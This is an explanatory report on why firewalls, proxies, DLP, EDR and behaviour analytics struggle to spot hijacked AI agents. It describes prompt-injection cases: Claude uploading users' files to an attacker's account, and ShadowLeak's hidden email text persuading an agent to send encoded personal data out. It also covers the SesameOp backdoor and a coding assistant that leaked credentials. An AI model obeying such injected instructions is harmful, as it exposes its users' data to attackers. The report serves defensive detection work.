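# Detecting Anomalous AI Agent Traffic, and Why Perimeter and Endpoint Security Tools Miss It

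## What agent traffic looks like and what security tools record

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses actions that tools then carry out. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after producing an answer, an agent works in a loop. The model outputs a request, such as "fetch this customer's record", a program executes it, and the result goes back into the model. This repeats until the model outputs no more requests. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and move records between business systems. Most of the resulting traffic is machine-to-machine, made up of requests between agents, models, tools and online services that no person starts individually.

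Companies monitor their data with two kinds of security tools. Perimeter tools (firewalls, web proxies and cloud access brokers) check the traffic that crosses the organisation's boundary. Endpoint tools run on the organisation's computers and record programs, files and connections. Both were designed for offices where people did the work, and their alarm rules still reflect that. An attacker who takes over an approved agent can exfiltrate data, meaning move it to someone not entitled to it, through destinations, accounts and programs that the company already allows, which makes the exfiltration hard to notice.

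### One ordinary run

A hypothetical mail-order company with a standard setup uses an agent to answer support tickets. The agent is a program on one of the company's servers. Two outside vendors run the help desk and the customer database as online services. At 02:14 a customer writes that a parcel has not arrived.

1. The agent's server opens an encrypted connection to the help-desk service and downloads the ticket. It presents an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another on an account's behalf without a password. An administrator approved that token once, months ago.
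2. The server opens a connection to the model provider and presents an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying customer. It sends the company's standing instructions, a description of each tool that the model may ask for, and the text of the ticket. Back comes a short piece of structured text that names the customer look-up tool and gives the order number as its argument.
3. The agent program hands this request, known as a tool call, to an MCP server. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common protocol by which agents reach tools and data, and an MCP server is the program that offers the tools. Here it runs on the same machine, so the message passes from one process to another without touching the network. The MCP server then opens its own connection to the customer database, with a second OAuth token, and returns the customer's name, address and order history.
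4. The agent's server calls the model provider again with the same API key. In the usual arrangement the provider keeps nothing between calls, so the program resends everything from step 2 and adds the customer's record. The response holds a draft reply and a request to send it.
5. The server connects to the help desk again, with the first OAuth token, and posts the reply. The help desk emails it to the customer from its own machines.

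The run takes a few seconds and involves no human login. It makes five network requests from one machine to three outside services, using three credentials. In step 4, the program sends the customer's address outside the company. This is normal operation, because the model can only use records that the program sends it. The tool call shows most clearly what the agent is about to do, but it crosses the network only inside the encrypted exchanges with the model provider in steps 2 and 4. In step 3, the program passes it to the MCP server within the same machine.

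*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes this local arrangement, in which the agent launches the MCP server as a subprocess and the two exchange messages over their standard input and output streams. Other companies use an MCP server hosted by someone else. The server running the agent opens an encrypted connection to that host, and the connection to the database starts from a machine that the company may not own. Companies also reach the model by different routes. A company can buy the same model directly from its maker or from a cloud platform, under a subdomain of the company's own. It can also use an aggregator that resells hundreds of models behind one address, a relay under any domain name, or a local model that needs no outside traffic. Most agents can switch between these routes with a single environment variable, so the address alone is weak evidence of which service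 is answering.

### What each tool records of it

A firewall sits where the company's network meets the internet and passes or drops connections. Its log of the run holds up to five entries, fewer if the program keeps a connection open and reuses it. Each entry gives the source and destination addresses, the port, the start time, the duration and the number of bytes in each direction. Such records, which leave out the content, are called flow metadata. Many firewalls also record the server's name, which a computer usually sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection. The firewall flags a connection that breaks a policy about who may talk to whom, or that goes to an address with a bad reputation. This works when an infected office computer connects to an unfamiliar machine, and it would work against a hijacked agent that sent stolen data somewhere new. But all the destinations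 in this run are on the permitted list. Network traffic also doesn't show which program opened a connection, as Canale and Soulis point out, and the address often belongs to a content-delivery network that unrelated services share.

A web proxy can record more because it makes the outside connection on the user's behalf. If the company has set it up to decrypt traffic, the proxy presents its own certificate, reads the request, encrypts it again and sends it on. It can then log the full web address, the size of the upload and the content. Without decryption, it logs little more than the server's name and the volume of traffic. Companies often exempt servers from decryption because many programs reject certificates they do not recognise. A proxy usually flags or blocks a request because of the site's category, such as gambling or newly registered domains, or because a download contains malware.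 Sometimes it also reacts to an unusually large upload. Proxies are designed for a person using a browser. The person signs in, so the log includes a name, and the proxy often responds to a doubtful request by showing a warning page that asks for confirmation. When an agent makes the request, nobody reads the page, and the program registers only a failed request. Ordinarily no warning appears at all, because uploading tens of kilobytes to an approved AI provider is normal use of the service.

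Cloud access brokers mainly monitor what accounts do inside online services. Some sit in the traffic path like a proxy, while others collect each service's activity log. Both kinds can record the account, the action, the file and the tenant (one customer's separate account space within a shared cloud service). A broker raises an alarm when staff use an unapproved service, when a file goes to a private tenant instead of the company's, when one account downloads hundreds of files, or when the same account signs in from two distant countries within an hour. These rules work well for people who sign in through a browser and handle files, but the support agent does neither. At best, its run appears as an integration account that read one record and posted one reply, and some vendors charge extra for logs detailed enough to show the read.

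Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) presents this mismatch as widespread, claiming that most organisations' security stacks date from a time when humans were the only actors and trust was verified in the browser. This is an assertion in the report's overview, not a survey finding, and Netskope, which publishes the report, sells a cloud access broker. Still, the claim fairly describes how brokers' rules are written.

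Data loss prevention (DLP) tools inspect the content being transferred. According to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*, they monitor email and messaging, computers and mobile devices, and cloud storage. The company first classifies its sensitive data, and the tool then alerts on unauthorised transfers. It searches for patterns such as card numbers, fingerprints of known documents, or labels that staff have attached to files, and raises an alarm only when a match is sent through a forbidden channel or to a forbidden recipient. Andrew Bales, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told IT Brew that these products developed around a sequence in which a user opens information, downloads it, and shares the download with someone outside. The support run involves no such download, because the record passes from the database into the agent's memory and then to the model provider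 inside a web request.

If the company decrypts that request and lets DLP read it, the tool will correctly find a name and an address, as it will on every ticket. Security staff must then either handle an alarm for each customer who writes in or allow the destination and lose the check on that route. A language model can also summarise, translate or re-encode what it has read, after which DLP's patterns or fingerprints may no longer match.

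DLP has trouble stopping even ordinary leaks. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era*, released on 9 October 2026, surveyed 433 IT and security professionals about their DLP programmes. Among those whose organisation had suffered data loss, 16% said that DLP had blocked the most significant incident before the data left. Only 29% of respondents could routinely produce a 30-day report of the sensitive data sent to generative AI tools. IT Brew adds that DLP caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left, but it describes the 16% as a share of detections, which is a different and less precise measure.

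The survey calls for caution, partly because the alliance, though a non-profit, produced it with Jazz, a company that sells its own DLP product. In its sponsor's text on the same page, Jazz calls the established rule-based approach broken. Each respondent also recalled only one incident. The answers cover leaks of every kind, most of which may have had nothing to do with agents, and a bad incident is by definition one that the controls did not stop. The number supports only the modest conclusion that, in many organisations, DLP does more to reveal leaks afterwards than to prevent them. Neither Bales nor the alliance's Hillary Baron recommends dropping it, since people still send each other files they should not.

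Of these tools, endpoint detection and response (EDR) monitors the machine most closely. It records each program that starts, the program that started it, the command line, the files it touches and the connections it opens. For the support run, the EDR log shows one long-lived agent process, an MCP server as its child, and connections from both to the outside services. EDR can therefore identify which program made a connection, which the firewall cannot, but it does not normally record what the program sent. It raises alarms for known malicious files and known bad sequences of events, such as a word processor opening a command shell, which suggests malware because documents do not need shells.

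That rule works poorly for agents. Canale and Soulis describe a working agent as a tree of processes: the host, its MCP servers, and the shells and browsers that these control. A coding agent opens shells as part of its normal work. A software installer or an administrator's script also holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twin" for a program that matches an agent's processes and connections but talks to a non-AI service, and they tested how often simple rules confuse the two. The support agent, by contrast, opens no shell if its tools run inside its own process or in one long-lived child process. The log then contains the same few lines whether a record was stolen or retrieved legitimately.

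User behaviour analytics relies on logs from other systems because it has no sensor of its own. Over several weeks, it builds a profile of each account covering its usual hours, places, devices, resources and volumes, often compared with those of colleagues in the same job. An account that departs far enough from its profile triggers an alert. For example, if a clerk who has worked office hours from Leeds for three years downloads 4,000 records from another country on a Sunday night, the time, place and volume are all unusual for that account.

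The agent was active at 02:14 because that is when the customer wrote. It never logs in, since its tokens stay valid. Its pace follows the ticket queue, and there are no similar accounts to compare it with. Hours, location and pace are therefore much less useful for spotting unusual behavior in an agent than in a person. Analytics software can still learn a profile for the agent's account, and an agent with one narrow job may well have a steadier profile than a clerk.

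This assumes that the agent has its own account. Help Net Security's *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (2026), which summarises a survey by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, reports that 53% of engineers log agent actions under their own identities or personal access tokens. In the same survey, 40% of organisations, and 46% of those in finance, had been unable to reconstruct an agent's actions. When an engineer and an agent share an identity, their activity is combined in one profile, which might include writing email at ten in the morning and changing two hundred files at three at night. The software will either alert constantly or learn to accept nearly anything. The figures come from a vendor and concern software development, so they don't directly measure support agents, but sharing an identity would make a behavioural profile unreliable in any setting.

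### How an agent comes to serve an attacker

An approved agent can start working for somebody else without any malware reaching the company's machines. The best-known way is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them. In the support run, the model receives the company's instructions and the customer's ticket as one stretch of text. Developers train models to give the company's instructions priority, but nothing in how models work guarantees this. A ticket could ask about a parcel and then tell the agent to look up other customers and include their details in the reply. Canale and Soulis cite benchmarks in which agents with tools obeyed injected instructions in a substantial share of cases.

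The injection and the theft can happen on different days. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a document that an agent retrieves during a routine search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour in an unrelated session weeks later. An investigator who has only the traffic from the day of the theft would not find the instruction that caused it.

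An attacker who steals a token may never touch the agent, because a service accepts an ordinary OAuth token from whoever presents it. A thief who copies the database token from step 3 can query the customer database from any computer. The company's firewall, proxy and EDR then record nothing, since no packet crosses the company's network and no program runs on its machines. Only the database vendor's log records the queries. They appear under the agent's usual account name, and an unfamiliar source address may be the only visible difference. The speed of the company's response therefore matters. In the Palo Alto Networks survey, organisations took 2.5 days on average to revoke or replace compromised developer credentials, API keys or pipeline secrets, as Help Net Security reported.

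Malicious tools are the remaining route. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the agent program includes that description in the model's input at every call. A hostile server can put instructions in the description, a kind of prompt injection that recurs with each run. Chu notes that the agent cannot distinguish such a server from a legitimate one. The server's code can also be dangerous, because a local MCP server runs with the permissions of the user who started it. It can read files and open connections regardless of what the model asks for, and it can forward a copy of each customer record while returning the correct answer. Local MCP servers are common, and companies often do not know they have them. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's measurement of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server and some of those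 servers were missing from the central inventory.

In each of these cases, the attacker can achieve his goal through actions that the company has individually authorised. Reading a record, calling the model and sending a reply are all allowed. Chu argues that harm from agents typically arises from the combination of permitted actions. A detector that judges each request separately will therefore not flag the attack.

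### Signatures, anomalies and the arithmetic of alarms

Security engineers divide detectors into two types. Signature detection searches for behaviour that someone has defined in advance as bad. Anomaly detection learns what is usual for a computer or an account and treats everything unusual as suspect. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the trade-off between them. Signature detection finds known attacks quickly but misses new ones. Anomaly detection can catch new attacks and the abuse of legitimate privileges, but an attacker who proceeds slowly can train the system to treat the attack as normal. Firewall lists, proxy categories and DLP patterns are signatures, user behaviour analytics is anomaly detection, and EDR products combine the two. Because a compromised agent abuses legitimate privileges almost by definition, much of the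 interest in new detectors has been in anomaly detection.

How good such a detector is depends on two rates. Recall, R, is the share of attacks that it catches. The false positive rate, F, is the share of benign cases that it flags. The person who has to answer the alarms cares about something else, precision, which is the share of alarms that are real. Precision depends on R and F and also on prevalence, p, the share of all cases that are attacks. Bayes' theorem connects them:

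precision = (p × R) / (p × R + (1 − p) × F)

The numerator counts true alarms, and the denominator counts all alarms, true and false. When attacks are rare, p is tiny and (1 − p) is close to 1, so false alarms far outnumber true ones unless F is also tiny.

Axelsson calculated this for a small installation with a few dozen computers. He assumed a million audit records a day and two intrusions, each of which leaves ten records, so p is 20 in a million, or 2 in 100,000. If the detector has perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. If recall falls to 70%, precision falls only to about 58%. But if recall is perfect and the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. With ten records to an event, the installation produces 100,000 events a day, and its one security officer gets around a hundred false alarms for every two real ones.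 Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff cope with that, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop believing an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The same calculation is discouraging for the support agent. Suppose the company handles 5,000 tickets a day and one run in 100,000 is hijacked, a rate chosen only for illustration. A detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 50 innocent runs every day, while a real hijack would occur only about every 20 days. About one alarm in a thousand would be genuine. In a laboratory test where half the runs are attacks, the same detector would have 99% precision. Anyone reading a precision figure for an agent detector should therefore first check how common attacks were in the test.

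Counting each account as one case softens the result, because a thief with a stolen token may use the same account for days. If one of a company's 50 such accounts is compromised, prevalence is 2%. A detector that kept the same 95% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate when judging whole accounts would be right in about two of every three alarms. Axelsson acknowledged that his assumptions suit anomaly detectors less well, because a stolen identity can leave traces across many records. Counting by account doesn't help with a single poisoned ticket, which affects only one run that the detector has to find among all the others.

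The formula assumes that the detector measures something related to hostility, but anomaly detectors measure unfamiliarity. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made this point in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on why machine learning was so little used in operational network intrusion detection despite its success in many other fields. Traffic on real networks varies so much that strange but harmless events are common. A system that has learned only what is normal can flag an event as new to it, but the operator must still work out whether the event is an attack. Sommer and Paxson called this the semantic gap.

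Agents widen the gap between unusual traffic and hostile traffic. Harmless changes can cause large departures from the usual pattern. For example, a product recall triples the number of tickets overnight, a new version of the model calls its tools in a different order, or a change in the refund policy makes the agent fetch two records instead of one. A hostile run can also look typical. If an injected ticket causes the agent to look up one wrong customer and put that customer's address in the reply, the run still consists of five requests to the same three services, with the same credentials and about the same number of bytes.

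## Theft through an approved AI service: the Claude file uploads and the SesameOp backdoor

Companies usually approve an AI service by its host name, opening the firewall to api.anthropic.com or api.openai.com so their agents can reach the models. But all of a provider's customers use the same host, with the same address and certificate, so only the credential inside the encrypted request distinguishes the company's account from a thief's. Security researchers used this gap to make Claude, Anthropic's assistant, upload a user's files to a stranger's account. Intruders in a real network also used OpenAI's servers to send commands to their malware and collect the results.

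### Permitted host, wrong account

Security researcher Johann Rehberger reported the first upload in October 2025 in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Claude's chat service can write code and run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic had recently allowed the sandbox to make network requests. By default, it could reach only a short list of hosts, mostly sites that programmers install software from, such as npm, PyPI and GitHub. The first host on the list was api.anthropic.com, which programs connect to when they use Anthropic's services.

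The list restricted hosts but not accounts. Anthropic's Files API, which receives uploads at that address, stores each file in the account whose API key is sent with the request. In Rehberger's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained injected instructions. Claude retrieved the user's last conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox and uploaded it to the attacker's account with a key the attacker had supplied. Each upload could carry up to 30 MB, and nothing prevented several in a row.

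Rehberger's attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused the instructions for a long time, partly because a visible API key made them look suspicious. He eventually found a version that Claude accepted, but he withheld the exact text. He gives no success rate, so his report shows that the attack could work, but not how reliably.

In January 2026 the security company PromptArmor showed the same route in Claude Cowork, an agent for office work that Anthropic had released two days earlier as a research preview. Willison (2026) linked to the demonstration on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Users connect a folder on their computer, and Claude works on the files in it. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the folder held confidential property documents. The user added a Word file with hidden instructions and asked Cowork to analyse the documents. Without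 asking the user for approval at any point, Cowork uploaded the largest file it could find, a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Haiku, a small Claude model. It also reported a successful attack on Opus 4.5, which was known to resist injections better, in a separate scenario where a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide. PromptArmor again gave no success rates.

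For detection, the main difference between the two demonstrations is where the upload started. Rehberger's upload went from Anthropic's sandbox to Anthropic's API and never touched the user's network. Cowork originally ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer, so the stolen file crossed whatever network that computer was on. Someone watching that network would have seen an encrypted connection to Anthropic, which Cowork opens all day in normal use.

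### Anthropic's response

Rehberger reported the flaw through HackerOne, a platform for vulnerability reports, on 25 October 2025. An hour later, the report was closed as out of scope because it was considered a model safety issue. He disagreed because the weakness lay in the default network settings and an attacker could exploit it deliberately. On 30 October, Anthropic confirmed that such flaws were in scope and blamed the closure on a process error.

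Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending data to third parties, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. PromptArmor objected that this was too much to ask of the general public, for whom Anthropic had designed Cowork. Approval prompts would not have helped much either. *How we contain Claude across products* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

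Rehberger had proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. PromptArmor found the route still open more than eleven weeks after his report. On 16 January, Apostol (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*, wrote that Anthropic was updating Cowork's virtual machine. According to InfoQ (2026), a proxy inside the virtual machine now accepts only the session token issued to that machine, so a request with someone else's key fails even though the host is permitted. This is close to Rehberger's proposal. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic counts the upload route among the risks it had missed. The fix protects Cowork's virtual machine, but it does not show that Anthropic closed the route in the chat sandbox, where Rehberger found it.

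Anthropic extended Cowork to the web and mobile phones on 7 July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic brings Cowork out of the desktop and onto web and mobile* (2026). Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* explains that business customers can now run sessions either on Anthropic's infrastructure or on the user's computer. In local sessions, the agent runs directly on the computer, and only the commands and code that Claude writes run in the virtual machine, which filters its own network traffic. Cloud sessions run outside the customer's network. If someone found another flaw of this kind, an upload from a cloud session would be as invisible to the company's firewall as Rehberger's was. The company would have to rely on Anthropic's records, some of which Anthropic provides through its Compliance API.

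### A backdoor that used OpenAI as a mailbox

SesameOp was malware rather than a hijacked agent, but it hid in the same kind of traffic. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (November 2025) describes a backdoor that the company's incident response team discovered in July 2025. A backdoor is a program that lets an intruder control a computer from outside. Defenders often find a backdoor because its channel for commands and results leads to a server that nobody else uses. SesameOp instead used OpenAI's Assistants API, a service for building custom agents, to store messages that the intruders and the infected computer left for each other.

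The messages travelled as follows:

1. The backdoor connected to OpenAI with an API key written into its own configuration. It requested the account's list of vector stores, which normally hold documents for a model to search, and looked for one named after the infected computer. If there was none, it created one. This told the intruders that a new machine had reported in.
2. It then fetched the account's list of assistants, up to 100 of them. Developers normally use an assistant's description field to explain what the assistant is for. Here the field held one of three words: SLEEP, Payload or Result.
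3. If the word was SLEEP, the backdoor fetched a message that gave a waiting time, and paused. If it was Payload, the backdoor fetched a message with a command and deleted both the message and the assistant from the account.
4. It decrypted the command and ran it on the infected computer.
5. It compressed and encrypted the output, posted it to OpenAI as a new message, and created an assistant labelled Result that pointed to it. The intruders could then collect the output from the account.

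SesameOp did not use a language model. One component was named OpenAIAgent.Netapi64, but it contained no agent. OpenAI reviewed the account, found only limited API calls and no use of its models, and disabled the key and the account. According to Microsoft, the backdoor used the API's built-in functions and did not depend on a vulnerability or a misconfiguration. OpenAI had scheduled the Assistants API for retirement in August 2026, which would end this version, but an intruder can adapt the method to any permitted service that lets an account store text and read it back.

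Microsoft's team found SesameOp by analysing files while responding to a serious intrusion, not by noticing strange traffic to OpenAI. The intrusion had already lasted several months. The team found web shells, small programs that run whatever commands they receive, on internal servers and traced the commands to malicious processes elsewhere in the network. The intruders had set up several Microsoft Visual Studio utilities, which are legitimate developer tools, to load malicious libraries at startup. The team then searched for other Visual Studio utilities with unusual libraries and found more files, one of which led them to SesameOp when they analysed it.

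The backdoor ran inside a legitimate program. A modified configuration file made the program load a malicious library, which decoded the backdoor and started it in the same process. Microsoft doesn't name the exact program. The computer's records would have shown the connection to OpenAI under the host program's name. Microsoft attributes the attack to espionage but doesn't say what data the intruders took or whether the victim used OpenAI for its own work. The intrusion as a whole lasted several months, but SesameOp may have been active for less of that time.

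### What the company's tools could have recorded

Neither Rehberger nor PromptArmor tested a company's security tools, and Microsoft published no logs from the victim. We therefore have to infer what each tool could have recorded, based on where the traffic started and what it contained.

| | Claude chat | Claude Cowork, January 2026 | SesameOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the traffic | Anthropic's sandbox | Virtual machine on the user's computer | Legitimate program on the infected computer |
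| Proxy without decryption | The user's browser connecting to Claude | A connection to api.anthropic.com | A connection to api.openai.com |
| Proxy with decryption | The conversation, but not the upload | The file and the attacker's API key | The API calls and key, with encrypted messages inside |
| DLP on decrypted traffic | No upload to inspect | The file's content | Unreadable text |
| EDR | A browser | An approved application's virtual machine | A developer utility with a strange library, connecting to OpenAI |

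In the Cowork case, DLP would have struggled to distinguish the theft from normal use, even with access to the file. The user had asked Cowork to analyse the documents, which would normally involve sending their contents to the same host under the company's account. A DLP rule for loan documents would flag both transfers or, if the company had exempted Anthropic, neither. The social security numbers might not have triggered a rule, since they were incomplete and many DLP patterns match only the full number.

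EDR on the user's computer would probably have missed the upload command, because it normally sees a virtual machine as one program with some network connections and doesn't see the individual commands that run inside. It could have recorded that the virtual machine read the loan estimate, but the user had connected the folder for that purpose.

### Restricting traffic to the company's own tenant

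The most direct way to stop traffic to the wrong account on a permitted host is to check the account. *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes Anthropic's version of this check, which is available to customers with Enterprise plans or Console organisations (the accounts through which developers use its API). The customer's proxy adds a header (a labelled line at the start of a web request) to all traffic bound for Claude, listing the organisations whose accounts the customer permits. Anthropic's servers refuse, with an error, any request whose credential belongs to an organisation not on the list. The check covers API keys and OAuth tokens as well as browser logins, and the suggested configuration includes api.anthropic.com.

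This would have stopped the Cowork upload, because the attacker's key belonged to an organisation that was not on the list. But it would have worked only if the virtual machine's traffic passed through the company's proxy and the proxy decrypted it, since a header can only be added inside the encrypted request. A laptop on a home network with no route through the proxy would have had no protection. Anthropic's *Tenant restrictions*, which covers a similar feature for its government customers, states this limit.

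Anthropic also tells administrators to set the proxy to overwrite the header on every request, not just add it where it is missing. It gives no reason, but the obvious one is that a hijacked agent that writes its own web requests could include a header naming the attacker's organisation. A proxy that only adds missing headers would let that header through.

Tenant restrictions have an advantage over anomaly detection because they don't depend on what is usual. They check whether the account is on the list, so a busy day or a new model version doesn't affect the result. The restrictions block a hijacked agent's upload, but security staff may not notice the attempted theft. An employee who opens a personal Claude account in the office gets the same error, and Anthropic mainly presents the feature as a way to keep personal accounts off company networks. Staff could tell the two apart more easily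 by looking first at refused uploads that carried an API key, because people with personal accounts mostly sign in through a browser or an app.

The restriction would not have stopped Rehberger's demonstration, because the upload started on Anthropic's side, where no company proxy could add the header. He also warned that other hosts on the sandbox's default list might allow similar attacks, and a header for Claude has no effect on an upload to GitHub.

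A tenant header would probably not have stopped SesameOp either. Entra Diff's *Configure Custom Headers* (2026), from a third-party log of changes to Microsoft's documentation, lists a header for ChatGPT that applies to chatgpt.com and its subdomains and takes the identifier of a ChatGPT Enterprise or Team workspace. SesameOp connected to api.openai.com, which is not in that entry. OpenAI may offer a separate control for its API, but a company that followed only this guidance would have restricted its employees' use of ChatGPT and left the backdoor's channel open.

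Blocking OpenAI's API at the firewall by default might have worked better there. Many computers have no reason to contact it, and the firewall can allow access for the few that do. Microsoft's advice to limit unauthorised access to services at the firewall and proxy is consistent with this. If the infected computer had no approved use for OpenAI, such a rule would have cut the channel. The rule doesn't help on machines where the approved agent needs the same host. Claude Code, for instance, cannot work unless the company permits api.anthropic.com, according to Anthropic's network requirements.

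### Decrypting the traffic at the proxy

Tenant restrictions need decryption, but a company can also use decrypted traffic for its own checks. The most useful check in these cases is for the proxy to compare the API key in each request with a list of the company's own keys and block requests that use any other key. This would have blocked the Cowork upload without any help from Anthropic. It would also have blocked SesameOp's requests if the victim's traffic went through a decrypting proxy, because the key in the backdoor's configuration belonged to an account that OpenAI attributed to the intruders.

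That assumption is plausible for part of the path. The backdoor used the computer's default proxy unless its configuration named another, so it would have followed the same route as ordinary web traffic. Microsoft does not report whether the backdoor would have accepted a decrypting proxy's certificate. If it had refused, the channel would have failed, which would have been good for the company but might not have produced a useful alarm. The backdoor would also have got through if the infected computer or OpenAI's address had been exempt from decryption. Someone also has to keep the list of keys current, because the proxy will block a team's agent if its new key hasn't been added.

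Searching the content is less promising. SesameOp encrypted its messages before sending them over the encrypted web connection, so a decrypting proxy would have removed only the outer layer, and DLP could not have found a card number or a confidential document in what remained. But the surrounding fields were readable, and a proxy could have recorded a vector store named after one of the company's computers, and assistants that appeared and disappeared with descriptions such as SLEEP and Payload. Security staff can easily write a signature for these words now, but they would have had little reason to look for them before Microsoft's report, and an intruder can change them in minutes.

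A more general clue is an account that creates and deletes assistants but never sends a request to a model, which is unusual for a customer of an AI company. OpenAI could check for this across the whole account, while the victim's proxy could check only the traffic from its own network. However, a developer testing an integration might briefly produce the same pattern, and an intruder could avoid it by sending the model a few unnecessary questions.

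In the chat case, a decrypting proxy could not have seen the upload itself, but it could have read the text sent to the user's browser. Claude's interface shows users what it is doing, and Rehberger's screenshots include the steps of the attack. A tool that could parse Claude's conversation format might have found the command to upload a file with an unfamiliar key. The file could already have been gone by then, and the proxy could not have stopped the upload, but the company would have had evidence of the theft on its own network. A proxy that checks only addresses, file types and upload sizes would have missed the command.

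### Checking which program calls the AI service

EDR allows a different check because it links each network connection to the program that opened it. Along with its report, Microsoft published a search that collects all connections from a company's computers to api.openai.com and groups them by program name. For each program, it shows how many connections the program made, on how many days, and from how many computers.

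A large company may make millions of connections to OpenAI in a month, and so few are likely to be malicious that judging them one at a time would overwhelm staff with false alarms. Grouping the connections by program gives an analyst a list short enough to read in full. Browsers and the approved agent should account for most of the traffic. A Visual Studio utility that connects from one computer every day would stand out, at least to an analyst who knows it has no AI features.

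For SesameOp, the program check is the remedy that best fits the evidence. It needs no decryption, and it would have worked even if everyone else in the company was allowed to use OpenAI. The investigators did something similar, but they searched for unusual libraries rather than unusual connections. Microsoft lists a separate alert in its EDR product for the technique that loaded the malicious library, and warns that unrelated activity can also trigger it.

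The search helps only if someone runs it and recognises the odd entry among harmless ones, such as a script that an employee wrote last week or an old application with a new AI feature. File names are also weak evidence of identity. If an intruder loaded the same library into a program that normally calls OpenAI, the malicious traffic would appear in that program's row. SesameOp contacted an AI service without being an agent, roughly the reverse of Canale and Soulis's behavioural twins, so a detector that treats the remote service as proof of an agent would have misclassified it.

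A program check would not have caught either Claude upload. In the Cowork demonstration, the approved application's virtual machine contacted the approved provider, which such a check is designed to allow. In the chat demonstration, the only program involved on the user's computer was the browser.

### A leak with no attacker

A third case involves neither injected instructions nor an intruder. The security vendor NordLayer presents it as a finding of its own product, AI Scout. TechRadar's *I leaked secrets* retells the vendor's account without naming the company involved or the AI service. There is no independent investigation to compare it with, and the story illustrates the need for what NordLayer sells, but nothing in it is technically surprising.

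A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to review proposed code changes. Under the project's written instructions, the assistant was to get an access token for GitLab, a platform for storing code, from a configuration file. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and the login for a business intelligence service. In each of ten sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file, which sent its contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked from a fresh copy of the project without the file, it retrieved all the computer's environment variables, which exposed more passwords. It then acknowledged the mistake and recommended replacing the credentials. TechRadar mentions no misuse of them.

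The engineer was probably using the company's account, in which case a tenant restriction would have approved every transfer. The program check would also have allowed the traffic, because it came from a coding assistant calling its usual AI service. Decryption with DLP is the only remedy with a fair chance of working here, because many access tokens have recognisable formats and a configuration file full of passwords looks quite unlike ordinary code. A rule that blocked such text on its way to any AI service could have stopped the leak in the first session. The rule would not need to distinguish theft from approved work, since the model provider does not need production passwords in either case. But it would also interrupt developers whenever an example or a test contained something that resembled a password.

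Behaviour analytics might have made things worse. The assistant read the file because it was following the project's instructions, so it may have done so from its first day. Software that built its baseline of the assistant's normal behaviour during those three weeks would have included the leak. It might then have raised an alarm only when the assistant collected the environment variables, after the passwords in the file had already gone out repeatedly.

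TechRadar advises keeping valuable passwords in a secure vault and separating sensitive credentials from each other. In this project, that would have meant giving the assistant a file containing only the GitLab token. The assistant would still have sent the token to the AI service in every session, but not the production passwords. The computer's environment variables would also have had to exclude other credentials, because the assistant turned to them as soon as the file was missing.

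## Leaks on the provider's side: ShadowLeak and the Dragos canary study

Many assistants read a customer's mail and documents from the provider's data centre. As with the upload from Claude's chat sandbox, a theft can then happen entirely on machines that the customer cannot monitor. In 2025 researchers demonstrated such thefts with assistants from OpenAI and Microsoft. In 2026 the security firm Dragos sent AI services prompts containing decoy secrets and detected strangers using the secrets.

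### ShadowLeak

Deep Research is a ChatGPT agent that searches through sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to their Gmail mailbox. In September 2025 the network security company Radware described an attack on this setup and named it ShadowLeak. The attacker sends an email with instructions in tiny or white-on-white text, which a person would not notice but the agent reads. The instructions tell the agent to find an employee's name and address elsewhere in the mailbox, encode them, and open a web address with the encoded text attached. The attack works when the victim later asks Deep Research to go through the mailbox, even if they never open the email or click on anything.

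| Step | Traffic | Does it touch the customer's network or computers? |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Attacker to Google's mail servers | No, unless a mail program downloads a copy |
| The user asks for a report | User's browser to ChatGPT | Yes |
| The agent reads the mailbox | OpenAI's servers to Google's | No |
| The agent opens the attacker's address, with the data attached | OpenAI's servers to the attacker's | No |
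| The user receives the report | ChatGPT to the user's browser | Yes |

The customer's tools could therefore record the question and the report, but not the theft in between. Even a proxy that decrypted all traffic would have had no upload to inspect. Google's records might show that OpenAI's service had read the mailbox, but the user had authorised that access.

The agent did not follow the instructions at first. Radware's final text told the agent that it had full authorisation, presented the attacker's address as a company compliance system and told it to try again if a request failed. The text also asked for the data in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, and described this as a security measure. Base64 does not keep data secret, but the tool that opened the address received only an encoded string instead of readable data. Radware reported that this version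 worked every time.

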